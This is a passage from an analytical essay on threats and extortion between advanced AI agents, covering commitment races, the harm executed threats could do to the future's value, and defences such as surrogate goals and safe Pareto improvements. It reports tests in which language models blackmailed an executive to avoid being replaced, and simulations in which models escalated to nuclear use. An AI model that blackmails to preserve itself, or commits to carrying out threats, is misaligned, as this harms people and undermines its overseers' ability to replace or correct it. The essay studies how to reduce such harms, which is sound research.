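A can also choose a policy before knowing how B will respond. It might prefer to be an agent that always carries out its threats, because such an agent gets more payments. If A sticks to that policy after B refuses, it will torture the victims even though it gains nothing by doing so. Each side wants the other to adapt to its policy, and reasoning about policies doesn't settle which side should adapt. Kokotajlo considers adopting this kind of reasoning, known as becoming updateless, equivalent to making many commitments at once.

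Philosophers had a version of this debate about nuclear retaliation. On the usual view, it is irrational for an agent to do something it knows will only make things worse, whatever it intended earlier. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention to retaliate, because the intention is likely to prevent an attack, it is also rational to retaliate if the attack comes. By 1994 he had given up this view about threats, though he still held a similar one about keeping promises. If capable agents accept his earlier view, they will honour agreements and also carry out threats that have failed, whereas if they accept his later view, they will only honour agreements.

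Committing to refuse threats may work somewhat better than committing to make them. An agent committed to extortion will do badly if most others refuse to give in, and several of them may join forces against it. An agent that refuses threats but makes none can live peacefully with others like itself. This is a good reason to expect executed threats to be uncommon among agents with experience of each other. It applies less to the first powerful AI systems, which may commit themselves before they have that experience, and to agents with very little to lose.

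Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that AI systems could make commitments easily, that some of them would be harder to retaliate against than any human, and that people do make brutal threats when no authority restrains them.

### What happens when people refuse to pay

Nobody has tested a threat to torture simulated minds. The nearest evidence comes from hostage-taking, nuclear weapons and experiments with language models, which all differ from such a threat in important ways.

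Kidnappers depend on threats against people whom others care about, and governments have different policies on paying ransoms. In *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017) collected cases of Westerners kidnapped by militant groups and pirates since 2001. Jihadist groups freed about four in five hostages from the European Union, where several governments reportedly paid, but only about one in four American hostages. They found no evidence that the American and British policy of refusing concessions protected those countries' citizens from kidnapping.

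Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) reached a different conclusion about deterrence in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared countries grouped by how often they made concessions, and estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013. The two studies' findings conflict on whether refusing reduces the number of threats, but not on what happens to hostages whose government refuses. A refusal policy could reduce kidnappings overall and still make each one more likely to end in death.

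Neither study is a controlled experiment. Militants may single out Americans for political reasons and value killing them as propaganda, in which case the deaths are partly a goal and not just the result of a failed threat. A kidnapper must also capture each victim and pay for guards and hiding places, whereas A only has to copy a file. On the other hand, kidnappers often have many future targets who will hear what they did, so they have a stronger reason to protect their reputation than a threatener who expects to meet only one target.

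Nuclear threats involve far greater harm, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This record is encouraging, but it covers only a handful of nuclear powers over about eight decades, and nobody would have survived to study a record that included an all-out nuclear war. Most of these threats were also meant to deter an attack, whereas A demands that B give something up, which is harder to achieve with a threat.

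Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that countries with nuclear weapons were no more successful than others at forcing concessions. Targets probably didn't believe the nuclear threats, because using the weapons would have had severe consequences for the country that made the threat. This supports the view that making a threat more terrible doesn't by itself make it more effective. The finding is weaker evidence about a threatener that could cause vast suffering on its own computers with 0.2% of its target's resources.

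### Tests with language models

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether 16 AI models from several companies would resort to blackmail. Each model controlled an email account at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

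The researchers deliberately gave the model few other ways to protect itself. In a variation, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The models date from mid-2025, so the rates are also a poor guide to how later models would behave.

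These results show that a language model can come up with a threat without anyone suggesting it, but not that it would carry one out. Anthropic measured whether the model sent a blackmail message. It did not test whether the model would expose the affair after the executive had refused and the model could no longer save itself.

Simulated wars come closer to testing that decision, because the models have to respond to each other over many turns. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced its intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose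 to give in or withdraw, even when it was losing badly.

Payne also found that conflicts escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. The opposite should have happened if agents generally avoided carrying out threats once they knew the other side was serious. But 21 games among three models is a small sample, and the models may have been imitating crises from the histories and novels in their training data. They also lost nothing by using the weapons, whereas a real threatener would have to give up resources it could have used for its own goals.

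## How much of the future's value executed threats could destroy

An executed threat can cause more suffering than all of human history and still destroy almost none of the future's value. Suppose a threatener tortures its victims for a year using a millionth of the Sun's output, and that this causes many times more suffering than human history has. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so the threatener would use only 2 × 10^-16 of its remaining energy. If each joule spent on torture did a hundred times as much harm as it could have done good, the loss would be about two parts in a hundred trillion of the value the Solar System could achieve. Threateners would need the Sun's whole output for nearly 50 million years to cancel all the good that the rest of its energy could do.

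The damage to the future therefore depends on what share of all its resources threateners spend on carrying out threats, over its whole length.

### Trade and threats

In *Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought essay that describes the bargain over the galaxies, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that this share could matter a great deal. They think only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best humanity could achieve, and that people are unlikely to agree on the values needed to aim for one. Their main hope is that a minority with the right values might get most of what it wants by trading with people who want other things. Advanced AI could help by making contracts that nobody can break.

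MacAskill warns in his summary of the essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that groups may bind themselves to threats as well as contracts.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why executed threats using a small share of resources could destroy most of the future's value. Suffering may matter more than happiness, or take less energy to produce. There may also be a limit to how good the future can be but no real limit to how bad it can be. With a large share, threateners could destroy most of the value even if suffering and happiness counted equally. Moorhouse and MacAskill also do not find it obvious that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. They conclude that threats could make a future of bargaining groups worse than extinction.

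They also admit that they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". Little public writing on it exists, partly because researchers hesitate to share work that can make readers more likely to use threats. Their essay shows how much damage a given share would do but doesn't estimate what the share will be.

### From a share of resources to a loss of value

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a short numerical example, which fits a simple formula. Count the best possible future as 1. Let *e* be the share of resources that threateners spend on executed threats, and assume that everyone else uses the remaining 1 − e as well as possible. If *w* is the harm ratio, then

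value = (1 − e) − w × e

Resources spent on torture do harm and can't be used to do good. Suppose executed threats take up a fraction e of all resources, and each unit spent on them does w times as much harm as a unit used well does good. If e is 1% and w is 1, the future loses 2% of its potential value. If e is still 1% but w is 100, the harm equals 100% of that potential value and the remaining good only 99%, so the future is worse than nothing. The harm and the good cancel out when e = 1 ÷ (1 + w).

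| Harm ratio | Value if 1% of resources goes to executed threats | Share that cancels all the good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.1% |

At a ratio of 100, the example is almost exactly at the break-even point. At a ratio of 98, the future would be slightly better than nothing but would still have lost 99% of its value.

The harm ratio here reflects the standards of whoever is judging the future, rather than the target's standards, as in earlier calculations. A target might give up a great deal to prevent suffering that someone else considers much less important.

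The formula treats the harm ratio and the share as separate numbers, but threateners may need fewer resources when the ratio is higher. In the earlier example, A had to threaten harm as bad as losing a fifth of everything B could achieve, which took 0.2% of B's resources at a ratio of 100. Spending 1% of all resources on executed threats would mean carrying out five such threats against every power in the universe. At a ratio of 1,000, the same five threats would do the same harm with 0.1% of resources.

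If threateners stake no more than they need to, the loss depends mainly on how many threats fail, and a high ratio lets them make more threats after some have failed. But only powers that care about total welfare are worth threatening in this way. If those powers owned a tenth of all resources, threateners would have to carry out about 50 threats against each of them to cancel the value of the whole future.

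The formula also assumes that everyone except the threateners uses resources perfectly. MacAskill doesn't expect that. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. According to Forethought, the arguments about trade and moral agreement moved him to nearly 10%, and further analysis brought him down to between 5% and 10%. His summary gives that estimate just after a warning that he is setting s-risks aside. If the resources not spent on threats achieve only a tenth of their potential, the formula becomes

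value = 0.1 × (1 − e) − w × e

A mediocre future is easier to ruin than an excellent one because it has less good to lose. With a ratio of 10, threateners could cancel all the good in a mediocre future by using about 1% of resources, compared with 9% in an excellent one.

### Whether pain and pleasure take the same energy

The harm ratio depends on a physical question and a moral one:

w = (D ÷ H) × m

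H is the most pleasure that one joule of energy can produce, D is the most pain, and *m* is how bad a unit of pain is compared with how good a unit of pleasure is. Carl Shulman introduced H and D in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which contains the argument about benevolence and energy that Sotala and Gloor discussed. He uses "hedonium" for computing matter that produces the most pleasure per joule, and "dolorium" for the equivalent for pain.

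By default, Shulman expects H to equal D. If a feeling has to be open to reflection and affect memory and decisions, it needs similar machinery whether it is pleasant or painful. A designer, unlike evolution, could also maximize either pleasure or pain.

A reader objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating nerves can easily cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. If pleasant states are also more orderly than painful ones, they should take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage because an animal can detect damage in one place, such as a burn, but has more trouble identifying what benefits it, and that an artificial mind would not need the same wiring.

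Shulman's reply is convincing for sensations, which a computer could produce regardless of what was happening outside it. It is less convincing for minds that want something in the outside world and know whether they have it. Satisfying a mind that wants a thriving planet requires building one, but frustrating that mind takes no such effort. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, harm could take far fewer resources to produce than benefit.

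Knutsson (2017) questions whether the comparison has a clear meaning. He likens it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient when nobody has defined a unit of either. One proposed unit is the smallest change in pleasure or pain that someone can notice, but a machine built to produce as many of those changes as possible might not seem to suffer very badly.

Efficiency is also different from intensity. The hardware that produces the most total pleasure per joule might produce many mild pleasures rather than a few intense ones. A threatener might not choose the hardware that produces the most total suffering. If the target dreads extreme agony above all, the threatener would choose whatever produces the most extreme agony per joule, and nobody knows how that compares with the most efficient way to make minds happy.

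Knutsson adds that hardware for producing pain may be easier to create than hardware for pleasure, even if both use the same energy to run. That could matter in an early conflict, but much less for a power that controls many stars, since it would have to design the hardware only once.

Magnus Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* that Shulman assumes the symmetry without justifying it. Vinding takes seriously the Epicurean view that nothing feels better than the complete absence of pain. If that view is right, no hardware could produce positive pleasure, H would be zero, and there would be no happiness to set against an executed threat. Shriver (2012) also rejects symmetry in *The Asymmetry Thesis*, arguing that recent empirical results make most symmetrical accounts of how pleasure and pain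 contribute to well-being implausible. But evidence about evolved creatures is only weak evidence about minds designed from scratch, so Shulman's default remains one reasonable guess among several.

### Whether suffering counts for more

Classical utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of pleasure and pain, so *m* is 1. If pain and pleasure also take the same energy to produce, using 1% of resources on executed threats lowers the future's value by 2 percentage points. A classical utilitarian who shares MacAskill's low expectations should worry more about people wasting the other 99%.

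MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) estimates *m* at around 4 to 10, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is correct, though the estimate comes from draft work. If pain and pleasure take the same energy and the future would otherwise reach a tenth of its potential, a 1% share would destroy about two fifths of the future's value at a weight of 4, and all of it at a weight of 10. Executed threats could therefore be disastrous even at a ratio well below 100.

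People may overestimate the weight of suffering because the worst pain they have felt is much closer to the possible extreme than their greatest pleasure is. Shulman suspects that someone who had experienced both extremes would be less inclined to prioritize suffering. Vinding replies that nobody has experienced the worst possible suffering either, so people could underestimate its weight for the same reason. He cites a meditator who reports many experiences of unusually intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive good. Vinding also suspects that an evolved drive to go on living makes people too ready to believe that happiness can make up for suffering.

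Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. For them, one case of extreme suffering, whether from an executed threat or any other cause, is enough to make the future worse than an empty universe. A vast future will almost certainly contain such a case even without executed threats, so they would judge threats by how much suffering they add.

On views that limit how good the future can be, the result depends on whether one subtracts harm before or after applying the limit. Suppose 1% of all resources is enough to reach the limit, threateners spend another 1% on executed threats, and the harm ratio is 10. If one subtracts the harm from all the good before applying the limit, enough good remains to reach it, and the future is still as good as it can be. If one instead applies the limit to the good alone and then subtracts the harm, the good stops at 0.01,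 the harm is 0.10, and the future is much worse than nothing. Even with a harm ratio of 1, the harm would then cancel out all the good.

A limit on how bad things can get would help only partly. If it were as large as the limit on how good things can get, Forethought expects that a future society would probably reach both, for a total value of zero at best. On this view, preventing threats could matter more than creating almost any amount of additional happiness.

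### Rare threats and expected suffering

Executed threats reduce the future's expected value even if they aren't certain to happen. A 10% chance that threateners will spend 10% of resources on executed threats reduces expected value by as much as a certainty that they will spend 1%.

There are good reasons to think that executed threats would destroy only a tiny share of the future's value in expectation. Few agents want suffering for its own sake, and carrying out a threat wastes resources. One of Shulman's readers suggested that competition in space would favour agents that use everything they have to reproduce, leaving little for hedonium or dolorium (matter optimised for pleasure or suffering). MacAskill expects people to fail to create good things more often than they create bad ones.

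In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) conclude that preventing extinction improves the future on average, judged by the welfare of everyone in it. If they are right, deliberately inflicted suffering on an astronomical scale must be rare enough for the good to outweigh it. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues reply that preventing extinction could make the future worse on average.

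A rare outcome can account for most expected suffering. DiGiovanni, drawing partly on work by Baumann, argues that the best way to reduce expected suffering is to focus on the worst plausible outcomes, because some futures could be far worse than typical ones. Suppose 99 futures in 100 contain one unit of suffering each, mostly as a by-product of other activities, and the remaining one contains a thousand units because of executed threats. Expected suffering is then about 11 units, and threats account for 10 of them.

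But suppose each of those futures also contains happiness worth a million units. The ten units then reduce the average value by only 0.001%. So threats could be the largest source of expected suffering and still hardly affect the expected value of the future. The Effective Altruism Foundation judged that threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering, which doesn't conflict with Brauner and Grosse-Holz's optimism.

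Averages can also hide a connection between good futures and threats. As the same reader of Shulman's post pointed out, the groups most likely to create hedonium are also the ones that rivals have most reason to threaten with dolorium.

Suppose half of all possible futures contain no such groups and are worth nothing. The other half would be as good as possible, except that 1% of the resources in them goes to executed threats. At a harm ratio of 100, these threats destroy all the expected value, even though the share of resources spent on them averages only 0.5% over all the futures. This is because the threats occur in exactly the futures that had value to lose.

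Another reader asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be as common as threats of extreme torture, since a group that wants more happiness would also respond to promises. Such promises would do far less damage, because keeping them would add happiness. But a threatener has to use resources to carry out a threat only if it fails, while someone who makes a promise has to use resources to keep it if it succeeds. A selfish agent that expects to succeed will therefore prefer to threaten.

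### Compared with extinction

If extinction leaves the future with a value of zero, its badness depends on how good the future would otherwise have been. The following figures show how likely executed threats that use 1% of resources would have to be, relative to extinction, for the two risks to reduce expected value equally:

| Harm ratio | If the future would otherwise be as good as possible | If it would otherwise reach a tenth of its potential |
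|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 times as likely | 9 times as likely |
| 10 | 9 times as likely | Equally likely |
| 100 | Equally likely | A tenth as likely |
| 1,000 | A tenth as likely | A hundredth as likely |

DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. If that is true of threats on this scale, a classical utilitarian who thinks pain and pleasure take the same energy to produce should be more concerned about extinction. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight and expects a mediocre future might be more concerned about threats, even if they were only a fifth as likely as extinction.

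Extinction may not reduce the future's value to zero, however. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He also gives about a 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle this part of the universe if life on Earth disappears or intelligence never evolves again. If such successors would create half as much value as humanity, the loss from extinction would be half as large, and so would every figure in the table. The successors might also threaten each other, which would make extinction less reliable at preventing executed threats.

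Some people also believe in an asymmetry: it is bad to create a miserable person but no better than neutral to create a happy one. For them, losing trillions of future happy lives is not a reason to prevent extinction, although the deaths of people alive at the time still are. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, concludes that the value of reducing extinction risk depends on how someone divides their confidence between this kind of view and *totalism*, which counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live. It also depends on how likely a global catastrophe is to end in extinction.

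DiGiovanni argues that moral uncertainty favours reducing s-risks, because most moral views agree that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what is good. The usual reply is that humanity should first ensure its survival, so that it has time to work out which view is correct. DiGiovanni answers that survival isn't enough, because people may no longer be able to act on what they have learned if AI systems take power from them or if civilisations spread too far apart to coordinate.

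The worst risk is not necessarily the best one to work on. DiGiovanni suggests that extra work on s-risks could be especially valuable because so few people do it, and because avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than creating a utopia. MacAskill suspects that increasing the good in the future is generally a higher priority, though he is far from certain. He expects bad outcomes to be less common than missed opportunities, and notes that many people who worked on s-risks have concluded they are "clueless" about how to reduce them.

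#### Imposing a risk on those who cannot agree to it

All of these rankings add up good and bad across different individuals. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, instead asks when it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk. A driver may be justified in speeding to get an injured passenger to hospital, even though this slightly raises the risk to pedestrians, but not in taking the same risk only to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls that pleasure a *pure benefit*, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He thinks it is especially wrong to risk someone's extreme suffering, without their consent, for another person's pure benefit.

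A happy life that would not otherwise exist may be a pure benefit too. If creating a vast civilisation gives its inhabitants happy lives but exposes other minds to the risk of torture, the minds at risk don't get the benefit. Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or create a flourishing future should generally not increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the harm ratio, so it avoids the dispute over units.

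This argument is stronger against rushing to fill the universe with happy minds than against preventing extinction. A catastrophe that killed everyone would harm billions of existing people, who have not agreed to that risk either, so saving them is more like driving the injured passenger to hospital. Knutsson also doubts that positive value exists. Someone who thinks happy lives are valuable in their own right may accept that the victims' lack of consent matters but still believe that enough happiness could justify a small enough risk.

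## What could prevent or shrink the harm

If a target had arranged in advance to dread the loss of something worthless as much as the creation of victims, an agent whose threat had failed could destroy the worthless thing instead of creating victims. Most published work on reducing the harm develops this idea. Other proposals would make enormous threats pointless, or discourage agents from making threats and carrying them out.

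### Surrogate goals

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort her by threatening to kill her. She changes her utility function from U to U + V, where V is a strong concern with preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now get as much from her by threatening to make the sphere as by threatening her life. If she refuses and he makes the sphere, Alice is unharmed.

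According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named them in a post a year later, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar. People can hardly rewrite their own values like this, although Baumann wonders whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work similarly. But AI designers could build in a surrogate goal from the start.

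Agent B, the target in the dispute over territory, could use a pointless computation as its sphere. Suppose B picks a program that repeatedly scrambles one particular long number, and comes to dread each watt A uses to run it as much as a watt used for torture. A can then threaten to run the program. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A wastes as much energy as it would have used on torture, but creates no victims. In the earlier example, where A stakes the equivalent of 0.2% of B's resources at a harm ratio of 100, the damage from an executed threat, by B's original standards, falls from 20% of everything B could achieve to zero.

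The surrogate goal does not protect B's territory. Baumann wants the target to give in as often as before, so if B used to surrender a tenth of its resources in response to half of all such threats, it still does. A also grows richer and may use its gains to extort others. Surrogate goals reduce only the harm from threats that fail, though B can combine them with other defences.

#### What a surrogate goal must do

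The surrogate goal must not interfere with B's other goals. Platinum spheres of exactly that size don't occur naturally, so Alice can ignore them until somebody threatens to make one. If B objected to wasted energy in general, it would spend its time shutting down other people's inefficient machines. B could also object to the computation only when somebody runs it as a threat, but B would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade. Baumann thinks making this distinction is quite difficult and may be a critical problem for preventing the worst outcomes from AI.

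The surrogate goal must also be separate from what B originally cares about. If Alice chose preventing murder as her surrogate goal, a death threat would target both goals. Even with the sphere, Bob might threaten both to make it and to kill her, to maximize the pressure on her. Baumann suggests making Alice's dread grow without limit as the sphere gets bigger, so that someone who wants a stronger threat would threaten to make a larger sphere. The scrambling program has this property because A can always run it on more computers.

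The surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive to A as before. If it makes extortion easier, B will face more of it, and if it makes extortion harder, A will keep threatening minds instead. This balance can shift because new mining technology could make platinum cheap, or industry could use up the supply. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to attack in the same circumstances as the original one. A computation that runs on the same chips as simulated minds comes fairly close, since better chips would make both cheaper.

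Finally, A has to believe that B has the new goal. If A thinks B is pretending, A will still threaten minds, and B is no worse off than without the surrogate goal. But once B has changed its values, it has a reason to hide the change, just as Alice would rather nobody knew about the sphere. Baumann therefore concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it. Advanced AI systems might also be able to check each other's goals by simulating each other faithfully.

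In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out a conflict between making a surrogate goal credible and keeping it from interfering with an agent's other goals. Observers learn what agents value mainly by watching what they do. Alice avoids danger every day, so Bob has good evidence that she wants to live, but she never acts on her surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres. She could spend some money on preventing them to convince him, but this would waste resources. Designers could avoid the conflict by making an AI's goals readable to everyone.

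#### Hidden costs and shared victims

B may also misjudge which threat takes A less energy. Suppose A has secretly built chips that simulate minds with 20% less energy than B thinks. A may then get more leverage from the same energy by threatening minds than by threatening to scramble the number, so it threatens minds. B could guard against this by dreading the scrambling 30% more than the torture, but A would then need less energy for an equally persuasive threat, so B would be easier to extort. If B knew exactly how much energy each threat takes A, dreading the scrambling slightly more would be enough.

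Surrogate goals can also fail when several agents care about the same thing. Alice's relatives don't want her to die either, so a threat to her life puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere affects only Alice, and Bob may go back to threatening her life. This is a serious problem for agents that care about total welfare, because they all care about the same victims. A could pressure ten such powers by threatening to torture one population of minds. If the powers had chosen ten different numbers, A would need ten separate scrambling computations to target their surrogate goals instead.

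The ten powers could agree on one number, but agents whose original concerns overlap only partly may not want to share a surrogate goal, because each could lose resources to threats that would otherwise have affected only the others. Baumann proposes a mapping that preserves the "distance" between goals, so that agents with similar concerns get similar surrogates. The agents would need to coordinate on almost completely arbitrary choices, and some would be tempted to cheat by picking an unusual surrogate goal, which might attract fewer threats, or a popular one, which might be safer if the other agents who hold it are powerful enough to forbid threats against it.

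#### Would the agent keep its surrogate goal?

Yudkowsky objects that a surrogate goal isn't stable under reflection, because an agent that has one would want to change its values again. Now that Alice truly dreads the sphere, she has the same reason as before to add another meaningless goal to protect herself from threats to make it, and then another to protect that one. Or she might delete the sphere from her values so that nobody could use it against her.

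Baumann replies that Alice can commit to keeping her new values, for example by caring about keeping them for its own sake. He admits that nobody knows exactly how to implement this, and that an agent that can't change its values at all may later discover a good reason to change them. An agent with an updateless decision theory may not need the commitment, because it can take threats about platinum spheres seriously as a matter of policy without changing its values. But the surrogate goal then depends on the agent's decision theory.

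A surrogate goal might also protect against accidents such as the sign error that made a language model produce its worst output. If the sphere is the worst thing in an AI's utility function, an AI that mistakenly minimised that function would make platinum spheres rather than cause misery. Baumann offers this in answer to Robert Miles, who asked whether any utility function gives good outcomes when maximised without giving bad ones when minimised. Armstrong's answer was to pick two excellent outcomes and assign 1 to one, −1 to the other and 0 to everything else.

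### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies the idea in games where players send representatives to act for them. The players can jointly tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value outcomes differently than the players do.

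*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* opens with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want to annex the desert between them because geologists have just found oil there. If both send troops, they will fight. They could instead send representatives without troops and have them treat conflicting claims as if they were as bad as war. The representatives would then make the same demands as before, but no one would die if they failed to agree.

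A version of Chicken shows how this works with numbers. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the second driver an extra option, to concede, which is worth 8 to the first driver and nothing to the second. The second driver would never choose it alone, because swerving is always better for that driver. But the two can agree in advance to use this option and share the 8. In each cell, the first driver's payoff comes first:

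| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 becomes −2, −2 | 5, 1 becomes 5, 3 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 becomes 3, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 4, 4 |

The drivers now each write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, after committing to act on the result. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives them 3 of the 8, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery gives them a 5-in-12 chance of crashing and otherwise makes both swerve, so each gets −2 on average.

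Every payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, so each driver has the same reasons to dare as before. Both can therefore expect to write down the move they would have made in the original game, and neither does worse in any cell. Both should accept the change even if each is sure that the other would have swerved. They would not both accept a coin toss to decide who swerves, because a driver who was certain of winning would have nothing to gain from it.

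A surrogate goal changes only one cell in the earlier table of extortion with two commitments, the cell where A has committed to punish and B has committed to refuse. B's loss there falls from 20 to 0, while A still loses 0.2. When B is free to comply, A still gains 10 and B still loses 10.

#### Renegotiating after bargaining fails

Agents can also keep their original strategies and agree on what to do if those strategies lead to conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit programs that can read each other's code. A *renegotiation* program follows its owner's original strategy unless the result would be wasteful and the other program can also renegotiate. In that case, both programs switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

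DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 plan, describes two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands 50% whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then both try to seize control without any doomsday device. The agenda also mentions a possible historical precedent, single combat, in which two armies let a duel settle the matter.

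DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under certain conditions on what the players believe about each other, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. Each is also guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. The agenda describes this as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. With this guarantee, B would lose at most the tenth of its territory that A demanded, rather than the 20% it would lose from an executed threat. The paper also proves that renegotiation can't guarantee anything better, so B could still lose that tenth.

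#### Why agents might not adopt them

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without encouragement, but not with overwhelming probability. An agent might worry that others will demand more once they know that failed bargaining would do less damage, much as insured people may take more risks. It would then agree to an improvement only if the others' demands didn't depend on whether it agreed. The agents might also insist on different improvements, which would bring back the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid.

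Sauerberg and Oesterheld found signs of this trade-off in computer experiments on random two-player games, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements available in many more games and increased the gains. But it also tended to make the players' preferred improvements harder to reconcile, since a payment that helps one player costs the other.

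Agents that can't read each other's code may still be able to make promises that others can check afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines several kinds, including disarmament, in which a player promises not to take certain actions. Such a promise is easier to check when the players are close together than when they are a hundred light-years apart.

Early decisions could rule these methods out. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then kills everyone, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have let the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it cannot consult people. The agenda includes testing whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and persuading AI companies to keep the option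 open where that is easy.

### Tests with language models

Whether an AI can hold a surrogate goal is partly an engineering question. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

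The researchers compared instructing the model in a prompt, training it on examples, and splitting the job into three separate prompts. With three prompts, the model first decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. It doesn't see the original threat when it responds, so it can't refuse merely because it knows that nobody would get hurt.

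Training matched the original responses best, with the three-prompt method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, for instance in a bush fire, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

These results are encouraging but cover only part of what a surrogate goal has to do. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old, and GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats. Before the researchers adjusted their instructions, some models gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real target might have other options, such as answering negative advertisements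 with positive ones, but there is no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money. Most importantly, the scenarios supplied the threats, so the experiment didn't test whether a threatener would choose the harmless threat.

### Limiting how much a target cares

Armstrong proposes cutting off an agent's utility function at a certain level, so that a threatener gains nothing by threatening more harm than that. Suppose B treats no outcome as worse than losing 5% of what its resources could achieve. If refusing raises the chance of the harm by 50 percentage points, B will give up at most 2.5%. At a harm ratio of 100, A has no reason to stake more than 0.05% of B's resources, a quarter of what it staked to demand 10%.

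This helps less than it seems to, because B's resources are large. When B owned a star and A demanded a tenth of its power, an executed threat caused about 250 million times as many mind-years in one year as all of human history contains. A quarter of that is still more than 60 million times the human total. To bring such a threat below the human total, B would have to limit its concern to less than a billionth of what its star could achieve in that year.

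A low limit is dangerous when something other than a threat causes the suffering. Suppose an industrial accident creates a hundred times as many miserable minds as it takes to reach the limit. B would give up nothing to rescue half of them, because it would count the suffering of the remaining half as just as bad as the suffering of them all. It would even prefer a plan with a 1% chance of rescuing everyone and a 99% chance of doubling the number of victims to one that was certain to rescue half.

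B could apply the limit only to harm inflicted as part of a threat, and keep its full concern for accidents. It would then need to recognise threats reliably, and A would have a reason to disguise its threats as accidents or by-products. A surrogate goal doesn't require B to care less about any real victim. But if A ignores the surrogate goal, a limit still reduces the number of victims worth threatening.

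### Refusing threats

B can also try to prevent threats by binding itself never to give in, but the victims will still suffer if a threatener has already committed to carrying out its threat.

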